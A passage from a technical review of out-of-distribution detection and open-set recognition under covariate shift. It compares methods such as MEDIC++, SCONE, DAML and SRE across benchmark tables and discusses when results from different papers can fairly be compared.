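Plain CORAL runs one network at inference, while DAML runs three. But CORAL was less accurate on the PACS domains it was trained on, scoring 90.35%, compared with 97.33% for plain training and 94.05% for DAML. The ensemble raised CORAL's accuracy to 97.48%.

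This comparison meets most of the conditions for a fair test, but it doesn't pair the classifiers with better out-of-distribution scores. CORAL with an energy or nearest-neighbour score might beat DAML, or DAML might gain more from those scores than CORAL does.

### Giving the specialists an open-set classifier

MEDIC++ trains for both tasks and uses one-vs-all classifiers to decide which images to reject. In one ablation, Wang and colleagues added these classifiers to plain training and to the generalisation methods MLDG and Fish, using the same ResNet-50 and number of images per training step throughout. The table gives OSCR on PACS.

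| Training | Ordinary classifier only | With one-vs-all classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| MLDG | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Fish | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| MEDIC | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| MEDIC++ | 82.4 | 85.2 |

MEDIC++ beats each of these pairs, so its training contributes something. But adding the classifiers to MLDG roughly halves the gap between MLDG and the complete MEDIC++, from 5.2 points to 2.7.

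MVDG, the strongest generalisation rival, had an OSCR of 83.21 in the main comparison but is missing from the ablation. If it gained as much from the classifiers as MLDG did, it would reach 85.7, above MEDIC++. It might gain less, so the combination is worth testing.

CORAL is also missing from the open-set results, although its accuracy was close to MEDIC++'s when all classes were known. On six datasets with standard settings, MEDIC++ averaged 62.9% and CORAL 62.4%, and CORAL was better on two. MEDIC++ averaged 64.9% with its own hyperparameters and the one-vs-all classifiers. Wang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the classifiers improve known-class accuracy, but the tuning and, on some datasets, longer training may explain part of it.

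### One rejection rule for several CLIP methods

A generalisation method built on CLIP can improve the joint measure without any training for rejection. *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, SRE, which alters training images with colour changes, blur and greyscale to imitate new conditions. A small added network then adjusts CLIP's attention, which determines how much each part of an image influences the result, so that the model labels both the original and altered images correctly. SRE averages the added network's weights only over training steps at which the two versions produce similar attention maps.

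For their open-set test, the researchers applied the same kind of threshold on class probabilities to SRE, untuned CLIP and three other CLIP tuning methods. Office-Home had 50 known and 15 unknown classes. TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, had eight known and two unknown classes. The table's last column for each dataset, $A_{\text{correct}}$, is average OSCR divided by average accuracy.

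| Method | Office-Home accuracy (%) | Office-Home OSCR | Office-Home $A_{\text{correct}}$ | TerraIncognita accuracy (%) | TerraIncognita OSCR | TerraIncognita $A_{\text{correct}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 83.7 | 76.8 | 0.92 | 35.4 | 26.6 | 0.75 |
| DPL | 85.9 | 77.9 | 0.91 | 57.5 | 43.3 | 0.75 |
| VPT | 85.1 | 77.8 | 0.91 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 0.74 |
| MaPLe | 85.6 | 78.1 | 0.91 | 59.1 | 45.0 | 0.76 |
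| SRE | 87.3 | 79.8 | 0.91 | 64.1 | 54.3 | 0.85 |

(The paper prints lower TerraIncognita averages for untuned CLIP, 34.3 and 25.1, but its results for the four locations give the values above.)

On Office-Home, SRE has the best OSCR only because it labels more images correctly. None of the tuned methods separates correctly labelled images from unknown ones better than untuned CLIP. On TerraIncognita, SRE improves both accuracy and this separation, and its H-score is 59.7, compared with 51.6 for MaPLe. So a better classifier is sometimes also better at rejecting unknown images, even with the same simple rule.

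The open-set test leaves out some strong competing methods. In the known-class test on Office-Home, GalLoP scored 86.0%, almost the same as SRE's 86.1%, while DPL, VPT and MaPLe all scored below 84%. The paper also uses only class probability as its OOD score. Its results therefore compare generalisation methods under the same OOD scoring rule, and can't be used to rank SRE against a combined method.

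### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

*Open-Set Recognition* found a strong correlation between accuracy and detection performance across classifiers. This encouraged the view that a team could choose the most accurate classifier and expect good detection as well, which would be reliable only if the two always improved together.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link between accuracy and OOD detection using a single architecture. They evaluated 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet in different ways, with 21 OOD scores and eight sets of unknown inputs. Earlier studies had often varied the architecture too, so a larger network could have improved accuracy and detection independently.

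Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of standard training, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, the correlation was −0.08, so close to zero that detection hardly changed, on average, as accuracy rose further, although the researchers describe the pattern as a rise followed by a fall.

The scores differed widely, which the average does not show. SCALE, which rescales internal activations, had the best average rank but did markedly worse on the more accurate networks. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, ranked second and did hardly any worse on those networks. The combination of training method and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, much more than either did alone. Only the type of unknown input explained more, at 34%.

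A team therefore has to choose the classifier and the detection score together, because a score that works on a standard ResNet-50 may work poorly on the classifier that is most accurate on snowy images. Krumpl and colleagues found that training with Mixup and similar methods compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which may be why the energy score failed on the Mixup network in the SCONE paper.

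The best score also depends on the measure. Krumpl and colleagues calculated one AUROC for unknown inputs against known images that the network labelled correctly, and another for unknown inputs against known images that it labelled incorrectly.

| Score | Correctly labelled known images | Misclassified known images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.13 | 83.96 |
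| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 |

OSCR depends only on the first column, where the softmax probability is slightly ahead. Ordinary AUROC uses both columns and ranks the other two scores higher, because it rewards accepting images that the network has mislabelled. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) discourages the use of AUROC for open-set systems because it can lead to wrong conclusions. That study tests every combination of three training methods and five scores, which is the right design for finding a method and score that work well together.

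The known images in Krumpl and colleagues' study are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their results don't show how the pairs behave under covariate shift. The MEDIC++ comparison does include shifted images, and accuracy is a poor guide there too. On PACS with GFNet, the generalisation method ALOFT was more accurate than plain training (90.30% versus 88.88%) but had a lower OSCR (78.36 versus 80.41). Adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to tiny deliberate changes, may relate to detection differently. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites benchmark results in which AugMix, PixMix and RegMixup improve both.

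### Why figures from different papers can't be ranked

Without a direct test, combining the best accuracy from one paper with the best FPR95 from another can mislead, because the same kind of model can score differently in different papers. For example, a plainly trained wide residual network correctly labels 75.05% of noisy CIFAR-10 images in the experiments of Bai and colleagues and 87.35% in those of Zhang and colleagues.

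Neither the raw scores nor the error reductions give a valid ranking of SCONE and DUL, because SCONE had noisy images in its wild data and the two baselines are far apart. DUL scored about three points higher, with 88.01% in the second paper against SCONE's 84.69% in the first, but SCONE removed 39% of its baseline's errors and DUL removed 5%.

Bai and colleagues trained on only half of CIFAR-10 because they needed the other half for the wild mixture, which may explain part of the gap. But the baselines differ by only 1.3 points on clean images, so most of the gap must come from differences in the noise or in how the two networks respond to it. SCONE scores almost ten points higher than plain training in its own paper, but up to nine points lower in the DUL paper when trained without wild data.

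Results on the same dataset may not be comparable across papers. On PACS, plain training correctly labels 88.12% of known-class images in the MEDIC++ paper but 49.69% in Noguchi and Shirakawa's, where the network is smaller and the source domains have different class lists.

### Newer benchmarks

Recent benchmarks make better tests possible, though few have been used to test pairs of specialised methods. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-FS-X, which divides both ImageNet and its shifted variants into known and unknown classes. Known and unknown classes therefore appear under the same conditions, as in the PACS tests.

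In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do something similar with 157,674 aerial and satellite images. They train models on 94 classes from one satellite collection, then test them on known and unknown classes in four other collections, which include drone and infrared images. A change of sensor is a natural covariate shift and is harder to handle than added noise.

*OpenworldAUC* (2025) tests ten rival methods for tuning CLIP, some aimed at classification and some at OOD detection, on ImageNet variants as well as ordinary images. It reimplements them all in a common implementation but treats the two kinds as separate competitors. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, compares SCONE, DAML, MEDIC, MADOD and one other method on the combined task. It tests plain detectors such as energy and softmax probability only on other tasks, so its results can be used to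 rank the combined methods but not to judge whether they were needed.

### The evidence for each kind of method

The next table gives one representative result for each source of information. Where a row names two rivals, the first is compared on accuracy and the second on detection. Each pair of values lists the combined method's value first. Results in different rows aren't comparable.

| Information and method | Data besides labelled source images | Strongest specialised rivals in the test | Known classes under shift | Unknown classes | Fair pairing run? |
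|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better score: SEM | None | Mahalanobis distance | Not measured | AUROC 88.5, 69.8 | No |
| Auxiliary outliers: DUL | Outlier images | Plain training; POEM | Accuracy 88.0%, 87.4% | FPR95 5.9%, 3.3% | No |
| Deployment data: SCONE | Unlabelled wild data | Mixup; Mahalanobis distance | Accuracy 84.7%, 79.2% | FPR95 10.9%, 12.9% | No; energy only, without wild data |
| Target domain: CoLOR | Unlabelled target data | CAC; domain discriminator | Accuracy 83%, 85% | AUROC 0.98, 0.91 | No |
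| Several domains: MEDIC++ | None, but several source domains | MVDG | Accuracy 91.1%, 89.8% | OSCR 85.2, 83.2 | Partly; with MLDG and Fish |
| Several domains: MADOD | None, but several source domains | IRM with energy | Similar accuracy | AUROC 88.7, 81.1 | Largely; several scores for each rival |
| Synthetic images: Gao and colleagues | Object outlines and an image generator | Simple augmentation; RPL | mIoU 54.1%, 48.6% | FPR95 1.0%, 1.2% | Partly; outliers with simple augmentation |
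| Vision-language model: EBM | CLIP's pre-training | CoCoOp with MCM | Accuracy 63.3%, 62.6% | AUROC 81.9, 76.4 | Partly; rivals not scored with ΔEnergy |
| Test stream: UniEnt | Unlabelled test inputs | SoTTA; unadapted network | Accuracy 84.6%, 86.3% | AUROC 87.2, 77.9 | No |

The first claim, that a combined method beats each specialist at the other specialist's task, is easy to support. For example, SCONE labels noisy images far better than a plain network with Mahalanobis distance, and UniEnt is far better than SoTTA at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution.

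The evidence that combined methods beat specialised ones is mixed. DUL accepts more unknown inputs than POEM, CoLOR is slightly less accurate than CAC, and UniEnt is less accurate than SoTTA. SCONE wins both comparisons in its row, but it had extra data, and ViM detects unknown inputs better when they are cropped LSUN photographs. MEDIC++ wins on PACS, but CIRL, a pure generalisation method, is more accurate on the digit datasets (84.91% versus 84.08%). The synthetic-image method beats the rivals in its own test, but CMFormer, which uses a stronger encoder, labels real bad-weather scenes better.

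MADOD provides the best evidence for the third claim, because it detected unknown classes better than every tested pairing of a rival network with a score, though its accuracy was about the same. In the road-scene experiments, a simple pairing of outliers with augmentation came close to the combined method at finding anomalies on ACDC-POC but was clearly worse at labelling known classes. DAML provides the clearest evidence against the claim, because CORAL and MMD equalled it on two of three datasets with only a probability threshold added.

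None of the specialised pairs in the table, each made up of a classifier and a separate detector, use the unlabelled deployment data that SCONE and CoLOR use. A team with winter footage could adapt a classifier to it and train a separate detector on the same images. Until someone tests such a pair, we can't tell whether SCONE's gain in accuracy over Mixup comes from the unlabelled data or from the energy margin.
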